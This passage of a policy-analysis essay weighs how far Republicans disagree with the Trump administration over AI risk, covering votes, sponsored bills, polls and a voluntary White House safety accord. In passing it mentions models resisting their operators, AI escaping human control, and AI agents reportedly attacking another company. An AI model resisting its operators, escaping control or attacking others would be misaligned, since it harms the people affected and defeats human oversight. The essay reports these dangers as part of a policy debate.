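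In Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), the Republican strategist Jason Roe says politicians who take up the issue will probably "reach beyond their base". That would help a candidate more in a general election than in a primary, where the base votes and many of its members want to stay ahead of China.

### The case that the disagreement is narrow

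On one reading, Republicans in Congress have never seriously disagreed about AI risk. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium was meant to protect children, artists and the powers of states. When Hawley asked colleagues to require tests for loss of control, only one Republican joined him. Moran is the only Republican known for sponsoring a kill switch. No sitting Republican publicly signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Those who accept federal safety rules, such as Cruz and Jay Obernolte, also want to override state laws, and they could not get that without offering federal rules in return. Republicans who describe a catastrophe usually mean terrorists with biological weapons or hackers working for China, threats that the administration's plan also covers.

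On this account, even the September dispute was about tone. Seven weeks before an election they expected to be difficult, Republicans told reporters that the danger was real, then went home without passing anything. Polls are also consistent with this account, since AI ranks low among voters' concerns and Trump's supporters hesitate when safety might make America lose its lead.

Sponsorship is stronger evidence of Republican views on AI risk than the lack of floor votes, because party leaders decide what reaches the floor. The Judiciary Committee approved the chatbot bill unanimously, but the Senate did not vote on it. Sponsorship is still an incomplete measure. Kennedy evidently takes loss of control seriously, yet he neither sponsored nor cosponsored the testing bill. Counting sponsors therefore underestimates how many Republicans are worried, though it may be a fair measure of how many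 will work on the issue.

Republicans' differing motives also matter less than they seem to, since a senator who supports compulsory testing out of worry about China casts the same vote as one who is worried about rogue AI. The motives do matter when the two dangers call for different rules, for example on whether a company must test a model before using it internally. A model that resists its operators is dangerous even inside the company, while a hostile state can misuse a model only if it can reach it.

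### The case that it is wide

The argument that Republicans disagree widely about AI risk starts with people outside Congress. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the first attempt to override state AI laws, and attorneys general from both parties twice opposed such attempts. Steve Bannon, church leaders and family-policy groups have asked for government approval of dangerous models, and large majorities of Republican voters want mandatory testing. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) accuse Republican leaders of trying twice to "jam" preemption into must-pass bills. Conservative media are also divided, and some commentators call AI an "existential threat" to civilisation, according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers*.

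On the other side are the president, a few advisers and investors, and congressional leaders who are reluctant to contradict him. If that is right, Republicans in Congress look united only because a small group controls the agenda. Disagreement would then appear when reporters ask members directly, as they did in the September interviews, and Cramer's remark about the least popular position in America would be roughly correct.

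This reading explains the polls better, but it groups people who want different things. A governor who defends state power may want no AI rules at all. The list of opponents is much shorter if it includes only those who have said AI itself might escape human control: Geoffrey Miller, probably Bannon, Kennedy, Moran, Dunn and some others.

The president's side is also too large for this account to be correct. Scott and Budd defended him to a reporter in a Senate elevator or basement when they did not have to, and their suspicion of the companies fits a long conservative argument about regulation and competition. In the AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans did not say that AI was moving too fast.

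The evidence shows wide Republican disagreement with the administration's claim that AI needs no compulsory rules. Most Republican voters reject that claim, as do a growing number of Republican legislators. The evidence shows only narrow disagreement over whether the United States should accept a smaller lead over China to reduce the chance of losing control of AI. Very few Republican officials have said it should, and Republican voters appear divided.

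### Did dissent change policy?

Trump's position on AI oversight changed considerably between January 2025, when he revoked Biden's order on it, and 29 September 2026, when AI executives signed an accord at the White House committing to internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for missing a deadline.

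The Republicans who contradicted Trump did not start the process that ended with the companies signing, though MS NOW's interviews may have added pressure. On 13 September, the day before Trump called the danger a hoax in a post, Johnson called for a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major laboratories. By 15 September he and Trump were "summoning" the executives to the White House, Roll Call reported. More than a dozen Republicans disagreed with Trump that week, and the companies signed 15 days after the post.

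There are other plausible causes. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, which gave officials a real incident to respond to. The executives were asking for more oversight themselves, so they gave up little by making a voluntary commitment, and it let Trump show that he had acted. Republican candidates needed an answer on AI before November. Democrats were threatening much stricter laws, and the companies may have hoped to make those look unnecessary.

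The accord's terms are better evidence of the Republican dissenters' influence than its date. Hawley wanted compulsory tests and legal liability, and the groups behind the letter of May 2026 wanted dangerous models to require government approval. The companies accepted neither and signed an accord close to what Johnson and Sacks preferred, in which the companies restrain themselves. If Republican dissent influenced the accord, it probably helped persuade Trump that he needed some policy on AI safety, without determining what that policy would be.

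Dissent had a clearer effect on federal plans to override state AI laws. Four Republican defections in the Senate were enough to defeat the moratorium in July 2025. When Trump ordered a draft preemption law that December, he told his advisers to exempt state child-safety laws, and the White House kept similar exceptions in its March 2026 proposal. Those concessions match what Blackburn and the governors had asked for. Republicans who feared losing control of AI have won no comparable concession. The nearest is the shutdown power in the FRONTIER Act, which the House has not voted on.
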